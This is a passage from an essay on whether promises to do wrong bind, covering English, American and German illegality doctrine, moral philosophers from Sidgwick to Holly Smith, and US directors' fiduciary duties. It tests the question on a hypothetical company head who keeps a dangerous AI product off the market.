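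Lord Toulson also mentioned ParkingEye, a car park operator whose demand letters to motorists contained some inaccuracies. The company had not known that the letters were legally objectionable and would have changed them if it had. Taking away its £350,000 in damages for breach of contract would have been excessive.

Lords Sumption, Mance and Clarke wanted a rule. In Lord Sumption's version, a court will not give effect to a right that the claimant derives from his own illegal act, subject to the old exceptions for people who were deceived or whom the law was meant to protect. He would have kept the reliance test but stopped it from depending on presumptions, so that the court would ask which facts it had to accept rather than how a party proved them. Mr Collier would then have won, because he needed to establish only that he had not meant to make a gift.

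The minority's main objection was about certainty. Lord Sumption admitted that the law had been a mess, but he did not want to replace it with a new one. He argued that if judges weigh a long list of factors that have no common measure, the result will depend on how each judge reacts to the facts. Nobody can predict how illegal something has to be for a claim to fail, and some judges are more censorious than others. Contract law needs predictability more than most branches of law, and he thought it wrong to make a person's contractual right depend on a judge's view of whether, in all the circumstances, it ought to be enforceable.

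Lord Toulson replied that the old rules had not delivered certainty either, and that he knew of no evidence of serious problems in countries with a more flexible approach. He added that merchants need to know where they stand, but that people planning something unlawful have a weaker claim to certainty. Lord Kerr pointed out that the Court of Appeal judges in Patel's own case had applied the supposedly clear reliance test and disagreed about whether Patel needed to rely on the illegality.

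The historical part of this reply is convincing, but the point about people planning something unlawful is weaker, since it does not apply to a business like ParkingEye, which did not know it was doing anything wrong. Lord Neuberger accepted the majority's method, but said that criminals have as much right to certainty in the law as anyone else, and that innocent third parties may also depend on whether a contract is enforceable. Lim argues that the majority's approach was not revolutionary, because the judges had already weighed competing policies in several recent cases, but he too thinks it needs refining to reduce the uncertainty.

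The majority's method partly resembles the view that an obligation to do wrong is overridden, since it gives the claimant's interest some weight against the illegality. The minority's rule is closer to the view that such promises are void. But all nine judges were deciding whether a court should act, so someone could consistently hold that Mirza's promise was morally worthless and that Lord Toulson's considerations are the right ones for a court.

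In 2020 the Supreme Court applied the majority's method to a woman who had obtained a mortgage by fraud. Her solicitors negligently failed to register the transfer of the property to her, and she sued them. The court allowed her claim. It said that judges should identify the relevant policies in fairly general terms, and look closely at the details of the case only when they assess proportionality.

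### A claimant who was not guilty

The latest major decision affects how far the doctrine reaches, although it is not about a contract. In February 2019 police in Devon detained Alexander Lewis-Ranwell, who had schizophrenia, twice within about two days. Mental health staff saw or spoke to him both times, and both times the police released him. Hours after the second release he killed three elderly men in their homes, under the delusion that they were paedophiles. A jury found him not guilty of murder by reason of insanity, and the judge ordered his detention in a secure hospital.

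He then sued the police, a health company, an NHS trust and the county council, arguing that without their negligence he would have been in hospital and would not have killed anyone. He wanted compensation for losses including his detention and lost earnings, and an indemnity against claims by his victims' families. All the defendants except the police asked the courts to strike out the negligence claim as illegal. The High Court refused, and so did the Court of Appeal by two votes to one, because he bore no criminal responsibility. Lord Justice Underhill, in the majority, thought humane and fair-minded people would regard him as a victim too.

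In January 2026 the UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Lewis-Ranwell (Respondent) v G4S Health Services (UK) Ltd and others (Appellants)* (2026). The five judges assumed that Lewis-Ranwell could prove his allegations, many of which the defendants dispute. They first considered what sort of conduct triggers the illegality doctrine, because it would be unjust if every trivial breach of the law did so. They held that the conduct need not be a crime for which the claimant is responsible. Insanity had excused Lewis-Ranwell from criminal liability but did not justify the killings, and unjustified killing, unlike a purely private wrong, concerns the public. A commentator in the University of Kent's *Acquitted but Denied* calls this a new rule.

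The judges then went through the considerations from Patel and found that allowing the claim would produce several contradictions. One court would be compensating him for a detention that another court had ordered to protect the public. He remained liable to his victims' estates, because insanity is no defence to a civil claim for battery, and the indemnity would have shifted that liability to the defendants. The victims' families would probably have failed if they had sued the same defendants directly. The judges saw some force in the argument that a trial might improve standards of care, but thought that inquests and public inquiries were better suited to that. They also found that refusing the claim was proportionate, given that he had intentionally killed three people. His claims under human rights law, and those against the police, appear to be continuing.

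The decision is hard on Lewis-Ranwell, who may have been no more to blame for his acts than a small child would be. Yet Patel, who agreed to commit a crime, recovered everything he had paid. The outcomes differed because Patel wanted to undo a transaction, whereas Lewis-Ranwell wanted others to bear the consequences of the killings. So we can infer little about how guilty a claimant was from the fact that he lost.

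### American and German rules

American judges were weighing policies in contract cases well before Patel. Under section 178 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a term is unenforceable if legislation makes it so, or if a public policy against enforcing it clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. The word "clearly" means that the test favours enforcement in doubtful cases. A judge assesses the interest in enforcement by considering the parties' justified expectations, any loss that a party would forfeit if the court refused, and any special public interest in the term. The judge then considers how strong the opposing policy is, as shown by legislation and past decisions, how likely a refusal is to further it, how serious and deliberate the misconduct was, and how directly it is connected with the term.

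Section 192 is simpler. It makes a promise to commit a tort (a civil wrong such as trespass or fraud), or to induce someone else to commit one, unenforceable on grounds of public policy. For example, if Ann promises Ben that she will cut down Carla's tree without Carla's permission, Ben cannot sue Ann for leaving the tree alone. Unlike Grotius, the drafters did not have to say whether Ann's promise created an obligation, and they left that question open.

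Money already paid is harder to recover under the Restatement than under English law, so Patel might have done worse in an American court. Someone who has paid for an unenforceable promise generally cannot recover the payment, although there are exceptions, for instance where refusal would cause a disproportionate loss or where the payer was less to blame than the other party.

In Kaiser Steel v Mullins (1982), the US Supreme Court considered Kaiser Steel's argument that its own promise was illegal. Kaiser had signed a national agreement with the mineworkers' union that required it to pay into the miners' health and pension funds for the coal it mined and for certain coal it bought from other producers. It did not pay for the coal it bought. When the trustees of the funds sued, Kaiser argued that the clause on purchased coal broke antitrust and labour law. The lower courts ordered it to pay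 anyway. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a court must consider this defence before ordering payment, because if the clause was illegal, a judgment for the trustees would compel conduct that Congress had forbidden. Kaiser could raise the defence even though it had agreed to the clause and retired miners stood to lose the money.

The court distinguished Kelly v Kosuga (1959), in which a buyer of onions refused to pay for part of his purchase, arguing that the sale belonged to an unlawful scheme to keep onions off the market and support the price. He had to pay, because paying a fair price for onions is not in itself an antitrust offence, and otherwise he would have got the unpaid part for nothing.

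In Germany, section 134 of the Civil Code voids a transaction that breaks a statutory prohibition, unless the statute implies otherwise, and section 138 voids a transaction that offends good morals. Someone paid under such a transaction may have to return the money, but under section 817 a payer who was also at fault generally cannot reclaim it.

### Promises that no court will order anyone to keep

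Lord Neuberger gave the clearest statement of the limit in Patel. He did not see how a court could order the performance of a contract that necessarily involves a crime, even a minor one, because it would be ordering someone to break the law. He thought it should not normally award damages either, since they are a substitute for performance it could not have ordered.

He illustrated it with a builder who, as he and his customer both know, will have to park illegally to do the job. If the builder refuses to do the work, the customer cannot enforce the contract, though he can recover whatever he has paid. If the builder does the work, the customer has to pay him in full. So a person who carries out a contract that was unenforceable beforehand may be entitled to the price if the offence is minor and incidental, but a hired killer is not entitled to his fee.

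It is less clear what courts should do about acts that are harmful but break no criminal law. In a 2014 case, the drug company Servier had obtained an injunction that kept a competitor, Apotex, from selling a medicine in Britain, and had promised to compensate Apotex if the injunction proved unjustified. Servier's British patent turned out to be invalid. Servier then argued that Apotex's claim for compensation rested on an illegal act, because Apotex would have made the medicine in Canada in breach of a valid Canadian patent.

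The Supreme Court rejected the argument. Lord Sumption held that the doctrine covers crimes and certain other acts that concern the public in the same way, among them dishonesty, corruption, prostitution, and breaches of protective statutes that carry penalties. It does not cover ordinary torts or breaches of contract. Lewis-Ranwell now makes it easier to apply the doctrine without a guilty verdict, but the act must still be unlawful and of concern to the public. Excluding ordinary torts does not contradict section 192 of the Restatement, which deals with promises to commit a tort, because Apotex was not suing to enforce a promise to infringe a patent.

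Judges have sometimes refused to enforce contracts even when the conduct involved was not unlawful. Prostitution was not in itself a crime in England when the coachbuilder lost his case. Courts also refuse to enforce some agreements that restrain trade, such as those that unreasonably prevent a person from working for a competitor, although choosing not to compete is lawful. Statutes can strike out particular terms, as some do with the silence clauses in AI companies' employment contracts. In Patel, Lord Toulson allowed that harm to "certain aspects of public morality" might justify refusing a claim, but he said that nobody had ever made their boundaries clear, and he did not try to define them.

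Suppose the investors sue the company head for keeping her dangerous product off the market. If releasing it would be a crime, no court would order her to do it, and the investors could not normally recover damages for her refusal. Company law also requires directors to obey the law. The case is harder if no statute forbids the release. Negligence generally becomes a tort only once somebody has suffered harm, so her decision to take a terrible risk may break no law when she makes it.

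An American court could still find a public policy against enforcing her promise, because the Restatement allows judges to derive such policies from the public welfare as well as from legislation. But its examples are mostly familiar ones, such as restraint of trade and interference with family relations, and a judge who added the release of a risky but lawful product would be recognizing a new kind of policy.

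## Philosophers on immoral promises, from Sidgwick to 1997

### Sidgwick on escaping one's duties

Judges can leave open whether an immoral promise creates an obligation, but a philosopher who asks what Sam owes his friends has to decide. Sidgwick reported the common view that a promise to do something immoral does not bind, because the earlier duty not to do it takes priority. He compared this to the legal rule that a contract to do what one is not legally free to do is invalid. He argued that if immoral promises did bind, a person could evade any duty by promising not to fulfil it, which he thought clearly absurd.

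Suppose Dan owes Carla £50 and would rather keep the money. He promises Ben that he will not pay her, and Ben, who dislikes Carla, accepts. If the promise cancelled Dan's duty to pay, anyone could get rid of a debt by finding a friend to accept such a promise. The rule that a promise needs acceptance does not protect Carla, because Ben loses nothing by accepting.

The argument shows that a promise to Ben cannot cancel the debt to Carla, but not that Dan owes Ben nothing. Dan might have a duty to each of them and still have to pay Carla because the debt takes priority. The word "paramount" fits this reading, while the comparison with an invalid contract fits the view that the promise is void. It would be absurd if Dan could escape the debt by making a promise, but concluding that the promise is void requires a further premise, such as Grotius's claim that nobody can transfer a right he does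 not have.

Sidgwick also saw that promises sometimes change what one ought to do. If I have promised all the money I can spare to an undeserving friend, I have a duty not to give it to a deserving hospital, although without the promise I might have had a duty to prefer the hospital. Some duties therefore give way to promises and others do not, but Sidgwick found the extent to which promises override earlier duties "practically somewhat obscure". He was unsure, for example, whether a promise to help a friend should come before giving one's children a good education.

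### Ross and Hart on conflicting duties

Cases like the hospital are easier to describe if duties can conflict. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, argued against G. E. Moore's view that the right act is always the one that produces the most good. Ross observed that an ordinary person keeps a promise because he made it, thinking more about the past than the future. If keeping his word and helping someone to whom he had promised nothing would do equal good, he would think he ought to keep his word. But if he had promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, he would be right to break the appointment to prevent a serious accident.

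Ross explained both judgments with the idea of a prima facie duty. An act is a prima facie duty if it is of a kind that would make it one's actual duty if it were not also of some other morally significant kind. Such kinds include keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, returning services, helping people and not injuring them. When these duties conflict, one has to study the situation and form an opinion about which is more pressing, and Ross thought one could never have more than an opinion. He answered the complaint that this leaves us without a principle for deciding by saying that Moore's followers are no better off when they have to compare knowledge with pleasure.

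He apologised for the phrase "prima facie" because it suggests something that only looks like a duty at first sight. He meant an objective fact about the act, which remains true even when another consideration is stronger.

On this view, Sam would both keep a promise and injure the bank's customers by driving the getaway car. Ross held that the duty not to injure people is more binding than the duty to help them, and that we should not steal from one person even to give alms to another. It would be strange if we could steal to keep a promise to robbers, so Sam should certainly stay home. But Ross also thought it self-evident that making a promise gives someone else a moral claim on us, and he made no exception there for promises to do wrong. If we take him at his word, Sam's promise is overridden rather than void.

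Hart (1955), in *Existe-t-il des droits naturels ?*, a French translation of his paper on natural rights, reached a similar result by different reasoning. He thought philosophers used "obligation" too loosely, for anything one morally ought to do. In his narrower sense, an obligation comes from the relationship between the parties, not from the nature of the act. If X promises Y to look after Y's elderly mother, the mother benefits, but Y has the right.

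This is why Hart saw no contradiction in having an obligation to do what one ought not to do. The promise settles who may demand the act, but whether to do it also depends on other things, such as the suffering it would cause. He therefore disliked Ross's terminology. He thought that calling the promise a merely prima facie obligation, and the avoidance of suffering the real one, confuses two kinds of moral reason and obscures what happens when we infringe someone's right for the sake of a greater good.

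The difference between Ross and Hart affects what the promisor owes afterwards. For Ross, a prima facie duty is not strictly a duty, so someone who breaks a trivial appointment with a friend to prevent an accident has done her duty. For Hart, she has still failed to meet an obligation to her friend, who may have grounds for complaint.

Hart's reasoning works well for the case he discusses, a promise that turns out to cause suffering, but less well for Sam's. He held that a right gives its owner a moral justification for limiting another person's freedom, and even that force or the threat of it is a fitting way to secure what someone has a right to. If Sam's friends had such a right, they would be at least somewhat justified in insisting that he drive, which is hard to believe. One could accept everything Hart says about conflict and still think that some promises create no right.

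### Thomson on the promisee's fault

Thomson (1990) took this position in *The Realm of Rights*. On her account, a promisee who accepts a promise gains a claim against the promisor. Only a considerable gain in good would justify the promisor in breaking her word, and she often has to compensate the promisee if she cannot keep it.

Thomson imagines two villains planning a coup. One volunteers to assassinate the President, and in return the other volunteers to assassinate the Vice-President and the Speaker of the House. The first then repents and kills nobody, which leaves his partner exposed and may harm him. She thinks the first villain owes his partner no compensation, and takes this as a reason to believe that his promise never gave the partner a claim.

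Perhaps this is because nobody can have a claim to an act that it would be wrong to do. This general rule is close to Grotius's conclusion, and Thomson found it plausible but rejected it because of a second case. You need a copy of Moore's *Ethics* by tomorrow morning, and a lot depends on it. I guarantee that I will get you one, then discover that the only copy I can get is in the locked house of someone who is out of town. I may not break in, though that is the only way to keep my word. But I cannot simply disregard the harm you suffer, even if my failure is not my fault, because I took on a responsibility when I gave the guarantee. Thomson concluded that you do have a claim, although it would be wrong for me to satisfy it.

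She suggests that the difference lies in whether the person who accepted the promise was at fault. You did nothing wrong in accepting my offer to find a book, but the conspirator was at fault for accepting an offer to commit murder. A promise that the promisor could keep only by acting wrongly still creates a claim, unless the promisee was at fault in accepting it, in which case the claim is "stillborn, forfeit from conception".

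Thomson also uses this exception to explain why promises obtained by force or fraud do not bind, so she did not invent it just for wicked promises. Suppose my barn has burned down with my stock inside, and I promise to pay a supplier the market price for replacements. If lightning struck the barn, I owe him the money. If he secretly burned it down to get my business, I do not owe it, even though my difficulty and my words were the same.

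Her test handles some cases better than Grotius's argument. Suppose that when Ann makes her promise to cut down Carla's tree, Ben reasonably believes the tree is Ann's. On Thomson's view Ben has a claim, so although Ann must leave the tree alone, she may have to pay for his losses. If Ben knows the tree is Carla's, he has no claim. The test also covers promises that become wrong to keep only later. The owner of the sword was not at fault when he left it with his friend, so he keeps his claim after he goes mad, even though his friend is right to refuse to return it. Courts draw a similar line when they allow a claim by someone who was less to blame than the other party.

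The argument from compensation is weaker than the test it supports. One could say that the conspirator had a claim, and that his guilt only bars him from demanding compensation when the promise is broken, much as Everet's guilt barred him from suing Williams. Owens rejects her conclusion. It is also unclear how the test applies to a promisee who did not know the act was wrong but could easily have found out, as an investor sometimes could.

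Thomson also held that the worse a breach would make things for the promisee, the stronger his claim, leaving aside distress that comes only from believing he has been wronged. If I swear to you that I will eat my spinach tonight, and you say "fine" out of politeness, you have a claim, but it has no force, because you would lose nothing if I didn't eat it.

### Two deans

In *A Paradox of Promising*, Holly Smith (1997) asks whether people can abuse the power that promising gives them to change the moral status of their own future acts. She takes her example from university administration rather than from murder or robbery, and compares two deans.

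In the case she calls Recruiting, Dean Allen wants Marilyn Jones to become head of the Chemistry Department. Jones will come only if she can hire three new members of staff. English and History need new staff far more than Chemistry does, so without a promise it would be wrong to give Chemistry the posts. Allen promises them to Jones. She accepts, leads the department well for years and brings the university large research grants. Most people would agree that Allen was right to make the promise and should keep it.

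In Nepotism, Dean Baker has money for one temporary teaching post. If she gives the post to Classics, that department will hold a fair search and hire her cousin, the best candidate. Other departments need the post much more, so it would be wrong to give it to Classics. Baker wants her cousin to have a job, so she promises the money to the head of Classics and later says she has to keep her word.

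If we simply declared that some act would be our duty next week, nobody would think that made it so. Smith worries that a promise seems to do nearly the same. She considers three limits on promising that might stop Baker and finds that none does.

On one view, a promise creates only an obligation, which other considerations can outweigh. A dean who has promised to refurbish a language laboratory should break his promise if budget cuts mean he could keep it only by laying off six secretaries. But on this view the promise still counts in favor of the promised act, so an act that would otherwise have been wrong becomes required when nothing outweighs the promise.

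Another explanation is that some promises are wrong to make. The obvious principle, that it is wrong to promise any act that would be wrong without the promise, has counterexamples. Allen did well to promise the posts when recruiting. An undercover police officer also does no wrong when he promises a Mafia boss to kill a rival, takes the payment as evidence and has the boss arrested. Even if Baker did wrong in making her promise, that does not settle whether she should now keep it.

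The remaining limit is that a promise must benefit the promisee, or at least be something he wants, and that he can release the promisor. Smith doubts that a promise must benefit the promisee. She borrows a case from Raz in which a man asks for a promise hoping the promisor will break it, to show a lady how unreliable the promisor is. The promisor knows this and means to disappoint him by keeping it. In any case, the limit would protect only the promisee. The head of Classics is happy to accept the money, and the people who lose by it are students and staff in other departments, who cannot release the promisor.

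People can abuse other powers besides promising in this way. If I am angry with my brother and know he is about to ask for my car, I can lend it to a neighbour first, and then it would be wrong to give it to my brother. Smith thinks the problem is easiest to see with promising.

### Nepotism in numbers

Part of Smith's answer is that a person deciding whether to promise should compare whole sequences of acts and choose the best, rather than judge making and keeping the promise separately. That explains why Allen was right. The good that came of winning Jones belongs to the sequence in which he makes and keeps the promise, and it outweighs the loss to English and History.

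For Baker, however, comparing sequences makes things worse. Suppose funding History has a moral value of 10 and funding Classics a value of 7. Keeping the promise adds 5 and breaking it subtracts 5. Making the promise has no value of its own. Smith's figures are 8 for other departments, 2 for Classics and 10 for the promise, but a smaller gap between the departments shows more clearly how a promise can change which option has the higher total. The middle column of the table gives the resulting totals.

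| What Baker does | Keeping adds 5, breaking subtracts 5 | Keeping adds nothing, breaking subtracts 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Promises the money to Classics and gives it to Classics | 12 | 7 |
| Promises the money to Classics and gives it to History | 5 | 5 |
| Makes no promise and gives the money to Classics | 7 | 7 |
| Makes no promise and gives the money to History | 10 | 10 |

The highest total in the middle column is 12, so Baker ought to promise the money to Classics and then hand it over. Sidgwick worried that a promise, once made, might excuse someone from a duty. This result is worse, because Baker has a duty to make the promise, and only because she is able to make it. If she had been unable to reach the head of Classics that day, she would have had to fund History. Smith calls this the bootstrapping problem.

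Her solution, in the right-hand column, is that breaking a promise is bad but keeping one has no positive value in itself. A promise therefore cannot raise the total of a sequence, and Baker does best to fund History without promising anything. The same holds whenever the promise has no useful effects of its own. Promising the worse act and doing it scores no more than doing it without the promise, and promising it but doing the better act scores less than doing the better act with no promise made.

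Allen's promise passes because it has effects that Baker's lacks. Smith gives a value of 11 to making the promise, since it brings Jones to the university, and 5 to giving Chemistry the posts afterwards, for a total of 16. If Allen had made no promise, hired a weaker candidate (a value of 2) and given the posts to English and History (9), the total would have been 11.

Smith denies that keeping one's word has value, though she admits that most people would say it does. They would mention trust, self-respect and the resistance to temptation that it can require. She answers that only some kept promises involve these. She adds that we do not think being able to keep a promise is a reason to make it, but we do think the risk of breaking it is a reason not to. Someone who already plans to go shopping on Saturday, for example, does nothing better by promising her secretary that she will. Smith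 also imagines two former students, Pete and Tom, who each give their old university $25. Pete had pledged the money and Tom had not, and nobody relied on the pledge. Pete's gift seems no better than Tom's, although Pete would have done wrong by not paying and Tom would not.

Lin, in *Promising to Do Wrong*, thinks this last argument proves too much. Sandra promises her secretary to shop on Saturday, innocently confuses the days and shops on Sunday, which makes hardly any difference to anyone. If Pete's kept promise made nothing better, Sandra's broken one seems to have made nothing worse, so breaking a promise would have no value either. Smith could reply that Sandra has an excuse, and that having one doesn't show she did nothing that needed excusing. Earl Conee had already proposed, in 2000, that neither keeping nor breaking a promise counts in itself, and that what matters is whether someone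 acts from a good or a bad motive. That deals with Baker, but Lin objects that a dean who promised money to the department that needed it most would not have less reason to give it just because his niece would get the job.

### Close balances and heinous acts

Under Smith's solution, Baker should not make the promise. If she makes it anyway, the right-hand column has 7 for keeping it and 5 for breaking it, so she must then fund Classics. A dean who does not mind doing wrong once can therefore get her cousin the job and truthfully say that she had to keep her word. Smith accepts this, reasoning that wrongdoing often creates new duties, such as the duty to compensate a person one has wrongly injured.

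She admits, though, that one could reasonably want to prevent this result, and she sketches a way to do it. If a promise is wrong to make partly because the promised act is a bad one, breaking it would carry no moral weight in itself. Any reason to keep it would have to come from people's reliance on it, for example because Classics had advertised the post and admitted students to the new courses. Thomson's test gives a different result because it depends on whether the head of Classics was at fault in accepting. If he knew nothing about the cousin or other departments' needs, he was not at fault and has a claim to the money. If he and Baker arranged the matter together, he probably has none.

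Baker's promise changes what she should do because the departments are only 3 points apart and breaking her word subtracts 5. If funding History were worth 15, it would still be worth 10 after that deduction, against 7 for Classics, and she should fund History despite her promise. Sidgwick's example of the hospital and the undeserving friend fits the same pattern. Giving to either is decent, giving to one is somewhat better, and a promise can reverse the order. Lin therefore distinguishes these promises, where the promised act would be acceptable if nothing better were available, from promises to steal or kill.

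Smith says that no promise could make a really heinous act right, because the evil of the act would always outweigh the obligation. Suppose that, apart from Sam's promise, robbing the bank is 100 points worse than staying home. If breaking the promise counts 5 points against staying home, he should still stay home, by a margin of 95. The promise is overridden here, and the 5 points represent the wrong that Owens thinks Sam does to his friends. Thomson would assign 0 points to breaking the promise.

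Both views give the same result for Sam, but with different kinds of assurance. Smith assumes that the evil always outweighs the promise, and the arithmetic does not guarantee it. If Sam had promised thirty accomplices, and each broken promise counted for 5, the total of 150 would exceed the 100 against robbing the bank. Smith could answer that broken promises do not simply add up, since she uses numbers only for convenience and admits that summing them is controversial. But she would then need to explain why they do not, or Sidgwick's escape would remain possible for anyone who made the promise to enough people.

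Thomson would need an answer for thirty people who accepted a promise in good faith and later learned that only a serious wrong could keep it, as a company's investors might. She does not need one for thirty robbers, because none of them ever had a claim.

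## What company law has asked of directors since 1919

Even if the head of a company has promised her investors nothing, they may still say that company law obliges her to pursue their profit. In an American corporation, the shareholders elect a board of directors, and the board appoints officers, such as a chief executive, to run the business. Directors and officers owe fiduciary duties simply because they hold those posts. Each state has its own company law, and Delaware's is the most influential because so many large companies incorporate there. If these duties sometimes required directors to harm outsiders for profit, the company head would still have a problem even if any promise she had made to investors were void.

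### Henry Ford's surplus

In the summer of 1916 the Ford Motor Company had just finished its best year. It had a surplus of almost $112 million, held nearly $54 million in cash and municipal bonds, and could expect to earn about $60 million in the year ahead. Henry Ford, who controlled the company, planned to cut the price of each car by $80, roughly double the plant and build a smelter so the company could make its own iron. He did not plan to pay the special dividends shareholders had come to expect. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the shares, sued for a dividend and asked the court to stop the expansion.

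Ostrander (1919) gave the Michigan Supreme Court's judgment in *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co*, reasoning that a company with so much spare money had to justify keeping it. Ford's justification did not help him, because the court found that philanthropic feelings had greatly influenced his policy. In a passage that Open Textbooks for Hong Kong reprints, Ostrander contrasted an incidental expense, such as a hospital for the company's employees, with a general plan "to benefit mankind at the expense of others". He wrote that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders", and that directors may choose the means to that end but may not change the end. The court ordered the company to pay a dividend of about $19 million but, as Kawaguchi recounts, declined to block the new plant.

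People often cite *Dodge v. Ford* as proof that directors must maximize profit. Rhee (2023) calls the court's remark about profit gratuitous, and the result did not depend on it, because the older authorities the court quoted already held that directors may not withhold profits arbitrarily. The decision also binds only Michigan's courts. The dispute was about how much of the shareholders' money Ford could give away, and no one in the case asked him to hurt people. A rule against giving that money away does not by itself require directors to earn more of it by injuring others.

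When it refused to block the plant, the court followed a rule that Ostrander said was not in dispute. Judges leave dividends and expansion to the directors unless they find fraud, bad faith, wilful neglect or an abuse of discretion. Under one of the authorities he quoted, an honest decision is final even if it proves unwise. Lawyers now call this the business judgment rule. In its modern Delaware form, a court presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that their decision served the company. Unless the person suing rebuts that presumption, the judge does not consider whether the decision was good. According to Strine (2011), in *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation*, the rule is meant to let directors take business risks in good faith without fearing for their own fortunes.

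The rule protects cautious boards as well as bold ones. If the board keeps the dangerous product off the market because it believes a disaster would ruin the company, shareholders who sue the board for being too timid will almost certainly lose.

The business judgment rule can protect a board that has not done what it should. Delaware judges distinguish the standard of conduct, which is what directors ought to do, from the standard of review, which is the test a court applies when somebody sues them. A director who makes an honest but careless decision may fall short of the standard of conduct and still win her case. So directors will rarely have to pay for forgoing profit under the rule, but it does not settle whether they had a duty to pursue it.

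### Breaking the law for profit

Courts have been much firmer about illegal profits. AT&T supplied communications for the 1968 Democratic National Convention in Chicago and then failed to collect the roughly $1.5 million the party owed it. Shareholders sued the directors. The trial judge dismissed the claim, but a federal appeal court, the Third Circuit, revived it in *Miller v. American Telephone & Telegraph Company* (1974). The appeal judges said that the business judgment rule would have protected the directors if they had merely decided not to pursue a debt, but the shareholders alleged an illegal act. The trial court's later opinion in the same case, from the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, explains that letting the party off could have been an illegal campaign contribution, and therefore a breach of the directors' duty to the company. The appeal court applied New York law, under which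 directors can breach that duty by an illegal act even if they meant it to benefit the company.

Delaware judges treat deliberate lawbreaking as a form of bad faith. Disney's shareholders sued over the hiring of Michael Ovitz as president and the roughly $130 million he received when the company dismissed him after fourteen months. The shareholders lost, as Potter Anderson's *Disney Affirmed* reports, but the judges also explained what good faith means. The Delaware Supreme Court's *In re The Walt Disney Company Derivative Litigation* (2006) is the usual authority for what a director may not do. Its examples of bad faith, in the Open Casebook extract, are intentionally acting for a purpose other than the company's best interests, intending to break the law, and knowingly neglecting a duty to act. Delaware lets a company protect its directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross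 carelessness, but not for bad faith.

The fullest discussion of lawbreaking followed a mining disaster. On 5 April 2010 an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Five years earlier the chief executive, Don Blankenship, had told his mine superintendents to ignore requests to do anything other than "run coal". One example he gave was building overcasts, which are part of a mine's ventilation system. Within days he wrote again to deny that he put profit before safety. In 2006 a fire at another Massey mine killed two men, and the company later pleaded guilty to criminal charges that included wilful safety violations resulting in death. A jury awarded $2 million to a safety inspector who said Massey had fired him for reporting violations.

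After the explosion, shareholders claimed that Massey's directors and officers had not tried in good faith to make the company obey the safety laws. The directors answered that Massey's rate of violations per inspection day was close to the industry average. Strine, then a judge of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, thought the claims strong enough to survive a motion to dismiss. Delaware law "does not charter law breakers", he wrote. The state allows its corporations to pursue only lawful business by lawful acts, so a director who knowingly makes the company break the law for profit is disloyal to it, even if it makes money.

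This resembles Grotius's argument from lack of power. A corporation has only the powers that the state gives it, and the state gives it no power to break the law. Its directors therefore cannot owe shareholders a duty to break it.

This rule is hard to use, which limits how well it can protect the public. Strine explained that the shareholders would have to prove that the directors knew they were failing in their duties, and that this is harder still with outside directors, who gain little from unsafe mining. Any damages would have gone to the company, while the miners' families had to bring their own claims. Strine pointed out that mine safety laws exist to protect miners, not shareholders. He refused to halt the sale of Massey to a rival, Alpha Natural Resources. According to Justia's summary of *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation*, the court eventually dismissed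 the claims because the people who had sued were no longer Massey shareholders after the sale. The suit therefore never settled whether the directors had knowingly broken the law. But in December 2015 a federal jury convicted Blankenship, who had been both chairman of the board and chief executive, of conspiring to violate mine safety standards wilfully.

Some scholars used to defend breaking the law for profit. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued in 1982 that a penalty shows how much Congress wants firms to give up to comply, so managers not only may but should break economic regulations when doing so is profitable. Taken to the extreme, this theory of "law as price" would oblige directors to commit profitable offences. Laster (2024), in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, replied that the argument "gets an F" in a course on Delaware corporate law, though it might pass in an economics course.

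### Harm to people outside the company

Many harmful things are legal, however, and a shareholder named James McRitchie tried to show that directors also have a duty to shareholders to avoid them. He sued the directors and officers of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, over negative externalities, which are costs that a business imposes on others and does not bear itself, such as those of pollution.

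McRitchie based his argument on the interests of shareholders, not the public. He pointed out that institutions hold 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares and spread their money across the whole market. If Meta raises its own share price by damaging the economy, such investors may lose more on their other shares than they gain on Meta. He argued that directors who owe a duty to shareholders should therefore refuse profits made by damaging the economy.

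McRitchie's complaint drew on press reports about Meta's internal documents. According to those reports, the company's own analyses linked Instagram to mental health problems among teenagers, and staff had found that a change to Facebook's algorithm made the site "an angrier place". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and controlling shareholder, refused changes that would have reduced the harm but also reduced user engagement, on which the company's advertising revenue depends. McRitchie also compared the $5 billion that the board said it spent on safety with the $44 billion that Meta spent buying back its own shares in 2021. Laster, a judge of the Court of Chancery, dismissed the case even though he had to assume at that stage that these allegations were true.

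Laster's main reason was that directors owe their duties to people only as shareholders of that particular company. He found this assumption in decisions going back two centuries. In Revlon (1986), the cosmetics company's directors favoured a buyer who had agreed to support the value of notes that Revlon had issued to its shareholders. Many of the noteholders probably still held shares. The Delaware Supreme Court nonetheless held that the directors had breached their duty by putting the notes ahead of the share price. Laster reasoned that if directors need not consider a shareholder's interests as a noteholder, they need not consider her interests as an owner of other companies.

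McRitchie's theory also would not always protect the public, a point Laster took from the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock. If all the firms in an industry produce less and charge more, investors who own shares in every one of them gain, while customers lose. A duty to diversified investors would therefore sometimes favour the harm that competition law exists to prevent.

Laster accepted that directors can and should consider how a decision affects employees, the economy and society, but only as a means to creating lasting value for shareholders. A company that consistently or profoundly harms the broader economy may become a "pariah" and be unable to create that value. He called externalities a serious concern and thought regulation should deal with them. Delaware can insist that its companies obey regulations, but if it tried to impose its own limits on lawful business, companies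 that disliked them could incorporate in another state.

So directors have no general duty to avoid lawful harm to outsiders, but whether they may choose to avoid it is a separate question. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) argues that the opinion's broad wording casts doubt on a freedom that boards have long had. The doubt is understandable, because if directors must seek the greatest long-term value for their own shareholders, and honestly believe that a harmful but lawful product would provide it, the standard of conduct seems to favour selling it.

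A board's freedom is narrowest when the company is up for sale. Under Revlon, once directors have decided to sell the company for cash, they must try to get the best price for the shareholders, and it is inappropriate for them to consider other groups' interests while bidders are competing. Suppose two firms are bidding for the AI company, and the one offering more money intends to release the dangerous product at once. The board could not accept the lower bid merely to protect the public. It could have refused to sell if it honestly believed the company was worth more on its own.

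### How the American Law Institute states the objective

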